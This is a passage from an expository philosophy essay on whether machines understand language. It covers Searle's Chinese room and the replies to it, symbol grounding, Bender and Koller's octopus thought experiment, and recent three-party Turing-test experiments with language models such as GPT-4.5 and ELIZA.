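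If Searle is right, understanding can't consist in passing the Turing test, because he passes it in both English and Chinese but understands only English. His argument is also a more serious problem for the evidence reading than Block's example is. Nobody could build Block's lookup table, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from a real machine's pass. But computers that run programs exist, and on Searle's view a program never gives its machine aboutness. A pass would then be evidence of aboutness only if the machine had something besides its program that could supply it.

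### The argument in three premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out formally. In slightly different words, it goes:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it.

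Therefore, a program by itself neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one. The Chinese room is Searle's support for the third premise.

Dennett and the philosophers David Chalmers and Margaret Boden reject the first premise if it covers programs that are running. A program on a shelf is formal, but in a running computer one physical state causes another. In a parody by Chalmers, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recipes are formal, form isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody shows that we can't infer what a process lacks from what its instructions lack. Searle could answer that a recipe calls for flour, whereas a program will run on anything, including, in his example, old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills, so whatever the beer cans contribute doesn't come from the program. But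 this doesn't rule out that understanding comes from the organization of the process, which is the same in beer cans and silicon.

Dennett also rejects the second premise as Searle means it. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of sentences, which are about things only because somebody interprets them. Dennett thinks that all intentionality is derived, and that we credit people with beliefs because doing so lets us predict their behaviour, as we can also do with machines. His view is easier to accept about other people's thoughts than about one's own.

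Rapaport's syntactic semantics conflicts with the third premise, which Searle considers close to true by definition. He argues for it by imagining that he gets bored in the room and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while somebody at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. He says the symbols have no meaning of their own because there is no limit to such readings. This argument is too quick, because Haugeland's coded arithmetic showed that nearly every reading of a rich set of strings turns it into gibberish, and a long conversation in Chinese would make little sense as a game of chess. Searle can still reply that even if only one reading fits, the people outside the room are the ones interpreting the symbols.

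In the 1990s Searle went further and claimed that computation itself exists only relative to an observer. He suggested that the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in their movements matches the program's structure. Block, Chalmers and Haugeland replied that a matching pattern isn't enough, because a computer running WordStar would have responded as the program specifies if someone had pressed a different key, and a wall would not. This reply succeeds, but it shows only that computers really compute.

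### Whether the whole room understands

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

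This answer shows that the paper and the room don't matter, but it assumes that if a person can't do something, no part of him can, which isn't true in general. A woman's immune system may respond differently to two viruses that she can't tell apart. Copeland makes the same point about the parts of the brain that solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball.

The philosopher David Cole imagines asking the room ordinary questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle. The program might also answer in Korean, with different memories and opinions, while its Chinese-speaking persona denies knowing any Korean. Cole concludes that if anything understands, it is a mind that the running program creates, distinct from the man and the machine, much as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. Philosophers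 call this the virtual mind reply. It shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese, the main evidence he drew from the room, isn't evidence against such a mind. It doesn't show that the mind exists, because a novelist's characters also have heights and breakfasts and understand nothing.

Searle also objects that the systems reply would count far too many things as minds. His stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, which could be described as running a program. He anticipates the response that stomachs don't answer questions, and says that the Chinese symbols are answers only to the people outside the room. This argument relies on the third premise again.

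### Robots, simulated brains and other people

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see and arms to act. Searle remarks that people who make this reply concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, so he understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running the program wasn't sufficient. But he thought Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link to the world, and that it was a fallacy to infer that no link would work. Fodor is right about the fallacy, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right link was. The exchange made progress, because people who rely on the robot reply have given up strong AI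 as Searle defined it.

In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions. Searle imagines the man operating water pipes instead, with a valve for each connection between neurons. The pipes produce the right answers, but he finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He doesn't acknowledge that his argument now rests only on the feeling that plumbing can't understand, rather than on the man's report of his own ignorance, as in the original story. People who think that the pattern of activity produces understanding have no reason to share that feeling.

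The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged this intuition by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. He suggested that, on Searle's view, you would go on talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle isn't committed to this, because chips that send signals to living neurons do more than simulate, and he allows that silicon might be able to produce thought. But he then needs to explain what would determine whether it does.

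Considering all three replies together, Searle concedes that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit intentionality to a robot that had a simulated brain and behaved just like a person, unless we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. This is the evidence reading of the Turing test, except that the evidence loses its force once we learn about the program. But discovering a program counts against understanding only if running a program can't be a way of understanding. Moor had made much the same point against Stalker, and Searle's only answer to it is the third premise.

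The other minds reply applies Turing's polite convention to the room. If we credit Chinese speakers with understanding because of how they behave, we should also credit a computer that behaves as they do. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. That distinction is sound, but he adds that the computation and the behaviour can exist without the understanding. He needed the room to prove that, so his answer won't persuade anyone who doubted the room.

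The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further objection to Searle. If beings with and without real understanding behaved identically, natural selection couldn't favour those that had it, and there would seem to be no real difference between the two. A defender of Searle can answer that selection favoured intelligent behaviour, which brains happen to produce through understanding, even if a computer could produce it in some other way.

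### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?* They agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese but reject his third premise. They say it carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion and assumes that the theory Searle set out to refute is false.

They construct a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion, in 1864, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. It concludes that electricity and magnetism can't amount to light. To support the third premise, a critic of the time might have imagined a man in a dark room waving a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell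 this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. The critic would have been wrong, because the man is producing waves of the same kind as light, but he moves the magnet about 10^15 times too slowly for anyone to see them.

Searle replies that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves are physical and have effects, so there was something for physicists to discover. Symbols are abstract, and their only power is to bring about the next step of the program. If the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, he says, they have abandoned strong AI, since on that view the physics doesn't matter.

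Searle is right that the luminous room analogy gives no positive reason to think that symbols produce meaning. Maxwell's supporters could point to many parallels between light and electromagnetic waves, and the Churchlands themselves doubted that programs made of rules for symbols would ever think. But they need only show that feeling strongly that something is absent doesn't prove that it is, particularly when nobody has a good theory of it, and the luminous room shows this. It is the most damaging of the replies because it grants Searle's description of the Chinese room and still blocks his conclusion.

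The example also supports a complaint about speed, because a program that converses well takes an enormous number of steps. Suppose a language model contains a trillion numbers and uses each in one multiplication for every token it produces. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 300,000 years for a single token. We picture a man with a rule book and a few baskets instead, so it is hardly surprising that we see no understanding there. Searle's argument has a similar problem of scale when he replaces the man with a gymnasium full of people who play the parts of neurons. The Churchlands calculate that he would need at least 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths.

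Dennett argues that the room wouldn't be intelligent because it is too slow. A creature that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is. The philosopher Tim Maudlin and Searle both disagree. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't decide that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's point is reasonable about competence, which includes answering in time to be useful, but Maudlin's is better about whether the room's symbols are about anything. The slowness gives us a reason to distrust our impression that the room doesn't understand, though it doesn't show that the room does.

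### The causal powers of brains

Searle held that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and that Martians with a different chemistry might. In his view, understanding is a biological phenomenon like digestion, and it depends on the brain's causal powers. His example was thirst, some kinds of which occur when the peptide angiotensin II makes neurons in the hypothalamus fire. A computer could simulate every connection involved, but he argued that this wouldn't make it thirsty, just as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest pizza and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

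Searle therefore adds a fourth premise, that brains cause minds. He infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain, just as an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car at the same speed. He also infers that an artificial brain couldn't get these powers just by running a program.

Churchland and Churchland ask exactly which of the brain's powers an artificial mind would need. Presumably it doesn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when it rots, just as an aircraft doesn't need to lay eggs. They describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, which the engineer Carver Mead and his colleagues had built from electronic circuits. These devices contain no neurochemicals, but they respond to real light and sound, and their output is very similar to that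 of the living organs. The Churchlands don't claim that the artificial retina sees anything, since it isn't connected to a brain, but it shows that a device can sometimes do an organ's work without the organ's chemistry.

The charge is fair, because Searle never says what the powers are, only what they produce. He also admits that his conclusion about them follows trivially from the claim that brains cause minds. Boden and the psychologist Steven Pinker think the relevant power is the way a brain organizes its activity. If they are right, a computer might have it too. Searle can rule this out only by relying on the third premise, so his appeal to causal powers gives that premise no extra support.

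Searle's comparison with simulated rainstorms, which get nothing wet, doesn't settle the matter either. A computer that simulates someone working out 2 + 2 does arrive at 4, though Searle says it isn't doing what the person does, because it has no idea that "4" means 4. Imitating competence well enough is the same as having it, while for experience the comparison with rain is at least plausible. The capacity of thoughts to be about things is the hard case, and we can't tell whether it is more like competence or experience without a theory of how it arises.

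### Rules that nobody wrote

Searle wrote that a computer's apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of the people who program it and use it. This was a plausible claim about Schank's program, whose script somebody had typed in. It fits a language model less well, because nobody composes the model's replies in advance. Its developers therefore can't be the source of whatever meaning the replies have, though its readers or the people who wrote its training text still might be.

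Learning does not save strong AI from Searle's argument. In 1990 he pointed out that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything that a neural network computes in parallel. The Churchlands answered that networks don't work by applying rules to symbols, so the argument doesn't apply to them. They are right about how a network handles words, but the multiplications that produce each token still follow rules. Given 300,000 years, a person could do those multiplications and find the next word of a Chinese sentence without learning what it meant.

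Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no complete set of human-readable rules could capture what a language model does. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a program made of hand-written rules, and expert systems have always been much weaker than language models. The argument isn't a strict proof, since a vastly longer rule book might succeed where the ones people managed to write failed. But it suggests that Searle's rule book, which he describes as simple instructions for matching shapes, is a poor picture of any program that could do what he supposes.

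*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese interrogator could ask the room to multiply any two numbers. Because there are infinitely many numbers, the book can't list every answer and must contain general methods, such as multiplication by repeated addition. The paper also criticizes the standard replies for arguing about who or what in the room understands without saying what understanding is. Both points are good, but competence requires general methods, and Searle had already granted that the room is competent.

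Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room persuades us because we picture a fixed rule book and a machine nobody can look inside. He says that modern learning systems differ from this picture in both respects, and that models trained on different kinds of data converge. Nonzero's essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes further, claiming that language models fatally undermine Searle's argument because they map words onto meanings. Searle would say that this mapping only produces more symbols. His critics then need to explain why a list of numbers inside the machine is a meaning and not just another symbol.

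Šekrst (2026) sides with Searle in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, comparing a student who learns by trial and error with a language model that criticizes and revises its own answers. She argues that the student grasps why a mistake matters and fits it into a wider understanding, while the model only adjusts to statistical patterns. She may be right, but she describes this difference without proving it. We could also describe the student's learning as changes in the strength of connections between neurons, without mentioning understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already applied Searle's argument to brains in this way, observing that they work by manipulating concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

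Fenoglio agrees with Searle that a model's tokens carry no meaning of their own. He thinks this is because the model lacks a speaker's standing among other people, whereas Searle thinks it lacks something that brains have. Fenoglio also denies that any behaviour could be evidence of that standing. On his view, even a perfect artificial brain would not by itself mean anything, which Searle would reject.

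Asking a model whether it understands doesn't give good evidence either way, because the man in the room could also hand out the Chinese for "Yes, I understand" or "No, I don't" without knowing what either meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". When the questioner brought up Searle, it answered that his argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand.

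Learning matters more in the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, since people do the adding with them. But he thought that a state gets its content from its history, through natural selection or learning, so a machine that learned in the right way could have real beliefs. A person who memorized Schank's rules would gain no such history with hamburgers. A language model does have a history of learning, but its training only corrected its guesses about the next word in sentences about hamburgers, not about hamburgers themselves.

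## The view that words need contact with the world

A machine that has learned only from text has never encountered the things the text describes, such as hamburgers. Many critics think this alone keeps its words from meaning anything. Their objection is narrower than Searle's, because they expect the right kind of contact with things to help, while he thought a camera would only give the machine more symbols.

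The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem for Turing's game in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He begins with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant knows nothing of Churchill and hasn't drawn him. Putnam then adapts the imitation game into a test of whether a player's words refer to things, and imagines a machine that passes. It can discuss apples and fields as well as anyone, but it has no eyes or hands and communicates only through a typewriter.

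Putnam argues that the machine's talk of apples no more refers to apples than the ant's line refers to Churchill. People can go from seeing an apple to saying they see one, and from saying they will buy apples to buying them. He calls the rules behind these steps language entry rules and language exit rules. The machine has neither, so it only goes from sentences to sentences. Two such machines could play the game with each other forever, even if the rest of the world vanished.

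Putnam considers the objection that the machine is linked to apples because its programmers had seen some. He thinks this link is too weak, mainly because the machine cannot detect whether apples still exist. That can't be quite the right reason, since we refer to dodos although there are none left to detect. But people can go and look for a dodo, whereas the machine depends entirely on what somebody types.

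### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

This difficulty is usually called the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more unfamiliar symbols, so the search never reaches what anything means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already had a language, though cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. For someone with no first language, he thinks it would be impossible. He thinks purely symbolic programs are in the same position, and that any meaning their symbols have comes from the people who read them.

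Harnad's solution starts from the senses. An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. It lets a system tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that separate horses from things one might confuse with them, such as donkeys. It lets the system identify something as a horse. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.

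Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognize the first zebra it sees. So only some words need direct contact with things, and the others are grounded through those words. This makes the demand for contact more reasonable than it first sounds, because nobody has encountered everything she can talk about. This account works less well for "and" or "justice", the words that conceptual role theorists like to start from.

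### Testing the whole robot

If words need this kind of contact, a typed conversation doesn't test the ability that matters most. Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything people can do among real objects and people, so that other people can't tell its behavior from a person's. The robot has to recognize and handle things as well as talk about them.

Harnad claims that this version is immune to the Chinese room. To show that the robot might not see, Searle would have to do everything it does without seeing anything himself. If he receives only the output of the robot's camera, he isn't doing everything, since the camera is part of the machine. If he also does the camera's job by looking at the objects, he sees them. The reply works well for seeing. It extends to understanding only if a man who looked at hamburgers while handling the Chinese symbol for them would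 learn what the symbol meant. He probably would, but he would be relying on a human mind that already knew what a hamburger was.

Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without a robot's abilities. He found it hard to imagine one chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" on the basis of nothing but "hearsay". French held, and repeats in *Peeking behind the screen*, that only something that had lived a human life could pass the typed test. If he was right, the robot version would be unnecessary. Both claims are predictions about behaviour, and language models trained on text alone have since done much more with hearsay than Harnad imagined.

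His claim about minds doesn't depend on that prediction. He holds that no test can guarantee a mind, and that if there were nothing it was like to have a thought, there would be no difference between a thought that is really about something and one that only seems to be. On this view, a robot that passed would have grounded symbols but might still not understand them. This also makes it harder to see why passing the robot test should count for more than passing the typed one, if neither is evidence of experience.

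### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents, which are the purposes people use the expressions for:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. For example, the intent of "Open the window!" is the speaker's wish that a particular window be open. Each expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same whoever says it. The listener combines this meaning with what she knows about the situation to work out the intent.

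Standing meanings and intents both involve things outside language. A model that learns only by predicting text is given expressions without the meanings or intents that go with them. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which expression goes with which meaning, just as nobody could work out the numbers in a phone book from a list of the names.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

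Bender and Koller expect the octopus to manage small talk, because these messages are mostly sociable and need only be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the reply's meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real sticks and a real bear. They gave the question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

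Later models do far better. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the models of that time often gave plausible answers to questions like the catapult one. Bender and Koller can't be defended on the grounds that the octopus overheard only two people while a model has read a great many pages about bears and catapults, because they insisted that the amount of text is irrelevant to their point. They argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies. The arithmetic about lookup tables shows that language models don't hold conversations in that way, so there is evidently some way to give sensible answers without memorizing them or ever seeing the objects they mention.

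A better defence is that Bender and Koller were writing only about systems trained entirely by predicting strings. Developers train chatbots further on people's ratings, and often on pictures, which may supply part of what those systems lack. The phone book comparison also exaggerates the problem, because sentences, unlike names in a phone book, contain many clues to what they are paired with, which is what people wanted to say. Bender and Koller accept this, and say that models learn a "reflection" of meaning. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a learner can recover from that reflection.

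Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German. Babies learning English came to distinguish Mandarin sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after watching Mandarin television. These findings are good evidence that children need someone to attend to things with them, but we can infer little from them about a system that reads far more words than any child could hear.

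### Reference through other people

Even if a machine can't connect words to things by itself, people may already have made the connection. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's sentences are like tracks that ants happen to leave in the sand or like a message from a student. In their example, a student named Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats the claim in a text message. The claim is false because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano.

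If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained such cases by the history of the name. People gave it to Peano, others learned it from them, and it reached Luke through that chain. Putnam had added that we often defer to experts about what our words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when she says "beech", so she is wrong if she calls an elm a beech. Putnam denied that his talking machine referred to anything, but his own work supplied some of the best reasons for thinking that it might.

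Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence as Luke and repeats his mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the model's input consisted of words that people have a history of using to refer, not bare form. This history can fix what the words refer to even if the speaker has no access to it, as in Luke's case. Whether the model can refer to Peano therefore depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses his name, not on whether it has any experience of him.

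Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models belong to the linguistic community. Belonging may require an intention to use words as others do, though not a sophisticated one, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention another defence, that models' words refer even though models aren't members of the community, because a model's training makes it sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

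One weakness of the comparison is that Luke already had a language and only added a name to it, which is the easier version of Harnad's dictionary problem. Mandelkern and Linzen's second example addresses this. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that he can refer to Peano. But we may agree so readily because Izzy is a human being who apparently wants something. Harnad thought it unlikely that a body without any senses would have a mind.

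The argument also concerns the model's words, not the model itself. If a photocopier reproduces Luke's message, the words on the copy refer to Peano, but the photocopier hasn't said anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly set aside whether a model itself refers. They convincingly answer the claim that its output is as empty as tracks in the sand, but understanding as aboutness requires more than producing words that refer.

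*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that a chain of use can connect "Paris" with a city, but points out that the chain doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas when the conversation requires it. We judge whether other people are referring to something by whether they can draw such distinctions, accept corrections and return to the topic later. By that standard, a model may have a derivative kind of reference.

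### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people on both sides have confused several kinds of grounding. They distinguish five, each of which connects the word "dog" with something different.

| Kind of grounding | What "dog" connects with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements stored in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
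| Communicative | What the other speaker takes "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation with another. Harnad's solution is sensorimotor. It ties the word "dog" to something like an image of a dog, but this leaves open what makes the image about dogs. Harnad would partly agree, since he wrote that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does. He thought the icon's connection with its object was simply causal, and that meaning arises only when the system combines grounded names into descriptions.

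Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on philosophical theories, including ones close to Dretske's, about how a physical state comes to be about something. On these theories, the state must first carry information about that thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't misrepresent fire, so it doesn't represent fire either. A state can misrepresent something only if it has a function, which it gets from a history of selection or learning. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because they did so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is in view.

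They then argue that some language models meet both conditions. A model's training text carries information about the world because people wrote it while dealing with the world. Further training on human ratings can give the model's internal states the function of carrying that information. If raters mark down a reply that puts Paris in Germany, training favours internal states that track where Paris is. The weak point is that raters reward what seems right to them. Where they are easily misled, training selects states because they help please raters, and it is unclear whether those states have the function of tracking facts about cities or only raters' opinions about them.

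Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether grounded models understand anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we would gain if their argument succeeded. It would remove one reason for denying aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière call grounded states a possible step towards understanding that is probably not enough by itself.

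### What images, tools and actions add

Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a later blog post that models now take in more kinds of data and are more often part of systems that use tools. Current models can therefore do several things that Putnam's machine and the octopus could not.

Bender and Koller imagined asking a model how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, and thought the question unfair to a model that had never seen text and pictures together. Developers now train models on pictures paired with captions, and by Bender and Koller's argument such a model could learn some meaning. This training also looks much like Harnad's suggestion that a network should learn names from sensory patterns with feedback.

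But Harnad's 1990 paper gives reasons to doubt that pictures solve the problem. He thought that people who planned to attach cameras to a finished symbol system were trivializing the problem, because picking out the things that words refer to is most of what thinking involves. He also wanted the connection between words and things to come from a history of dealing with objects, and a model that learns from photographs has dealt only with photographs.

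Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt the importance of images for a different reason. They imagine a sensorigraph, an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. This model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could, yet like a text model it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They accept that the recordings would carry much more information about the world than text does, so the example shows that the two kinds of model differ in degree, but the difference could still be large.

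Tools make a clearer difference to Putnam's complaint. A model that can search the web could learn that the apple harvest had failed, and one that can place an order could buy apples. These are rough versions of his entry and exit rules, though most of what comes in is still text that somebody else wrote. Code is a better example. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do, because it would never see one run. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result interacts directly with what it is writing about.

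Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested models in two sets of experiments. In the first, the models tried to improve how a compiler translates code into machine instructions, where it is hard to observe what makes a program faster. Their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the second, they adjusted the settings that govern how a neural network trains, where causes are easier to observe, and their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both cases.

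The total swing of 61 points is very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 33 to 91), and the two tasks differ in other ways besides how much one can observe. Still, the results suggest that acting on something and getting feedback doesn't ensure that a model's account of it is correct. They don't show that the account fails to refer, because a wrong explanation of a compiler is still about the compiler, just as Luke's mistake was about Peano.

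### What could settle the disagreement

The prediction about the octopus can be tested because it concerns what a machine will say. The cleanest test would take a model trained only to predict text and give it practical problems with ordinary objects that its text didn't cover. If the model kept failing however much text it had read, and improved once it learned from pictures or from handling things, that would strongly support Bender and Koller's view. Good advice on new problems would be strong evidence against it.

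Harnad's theory suggests another experiment, which is to give a text-trained model examples for a few words and test it on others. If text has taught it only empty symbols, each new word should need its own examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study of this kind with GPT-3. Researchers showed the model the numerical codes for some colours, and it then gave roughly correct codes for many others whose codes it hadn't seen. Numbers are not sensations, but the model didn't need examples for each new colour word.

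The claim about meaning is different. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which its people call "water", has another chemical composition. Suppose a company on each planet trained a model on the same text, word for word, and the two models came out identical. If a word's history determines what it refers to, "water" refers to different liquids in the two models' outputs. But neither talking to the models nor examining the numbers inside them could reveal this difference.

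Someone who thinks that meaning requires an intention to communicate can grant that a model gave A excellent advice about the bear and still insist that A supplied all the meaning. This was persuasive when the reply was "Cool idea, great job!", because A could have read almost anything into it. It is less persuasive when the reply tells A how to use the sticks and the advice works, because A's willingness to make sense of the words can't explain why they worked on the bear.

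## What happened when language models took the test

People have read meaning into computers' replies since 1966, much as the islander does with "Cool idea, great job!" That year Weizenbaum published ELIZA, the program Block used to show how easily a machine can fool people. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, played a psychiatrist. It split the user's sentence around a keyword and put one piece into a ready-made reply, so "I need a holiday" could produce "What would it mean to you if you got a holiday?" If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark. ELIZA stored nothing about holidays. The user supplied the subject and assumed that a psychiatrist who answers every remark with a question has a reason for doing so.

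People now call the tendency to credit such programs with human qualities the ELIZA effect. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that Weizenbaum objected to treating his program as a candidate for the Turing test. But the effect is a problem for anyone who runs the test, because fooling a credulous interrogator proves little. Experimenters therefore need to show that their interrogators would have caught a program as simple as ELIZA.

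### One hidden player or two

Many trials of language models have used a simpler game, where the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a person. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a version by Jannai and colleagues in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. The players were right in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games with a machine.

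Scores from this game partly depend on how trusting the interrogator is. Someone who trusts everybody will take every machine for a person, and someone suspicious will take many people for machines. In Turing's game, a person and a machine are both present, so the interrogator has to choose between them and can compare their answers to the same question.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with all three players. They posted their results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates from their university in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side,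 one for each witness, and sent the first message in both. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the instructions given to human witnesses, recent news, and facts the other participants would know, such as the pay. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and these two models because they had done best in an earlier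 trial of five prompts and seven models. They also tested ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with only the plain prompt.

They analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's win rate, in per cent.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
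| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the actual human in nearly three games out of four. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang and places to have lunch, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students most of the time. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent, not far below the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, which is another reason not to use 30 per cent as a pass mark.

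### Why chance needs a control

Jones and Bergen say that a machine passes if interrogators are no better than chance at telling it from a person. This is hard to prove, because a careless experiment usually fails to find a difference, and here that failure counts as success for the machine. Interrogators who clicked at random, for example, would give every machine a win rate of about 50 per cent.

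ELIZA was the control. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, far more often than they would have by guessing, so most of them were paying attention and the game gave them enough information to judge. The same people did no better than chance against LLaMa, probably because it imitated a person well.

ELIZA is a coarse control, though, because it shows only that interrogators could detect a very bad imitation. The plain-prompt GPT-4.5 is a better check of whether they could detect a fairly good one. It wrote fluent and sensible replies, and interrogators still picked the human over it in 64 per cent of games.

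The small number of games also weakens the claim that LLaMa was "not significantly worse than chance" among undergraduates. With the persona prompt, it won 49 of its 108 games against them, or 45 per cent. The sampling error is about nine percentage points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 36 per cent, which would mean that undergraduates could identify the human nearly two times in three.

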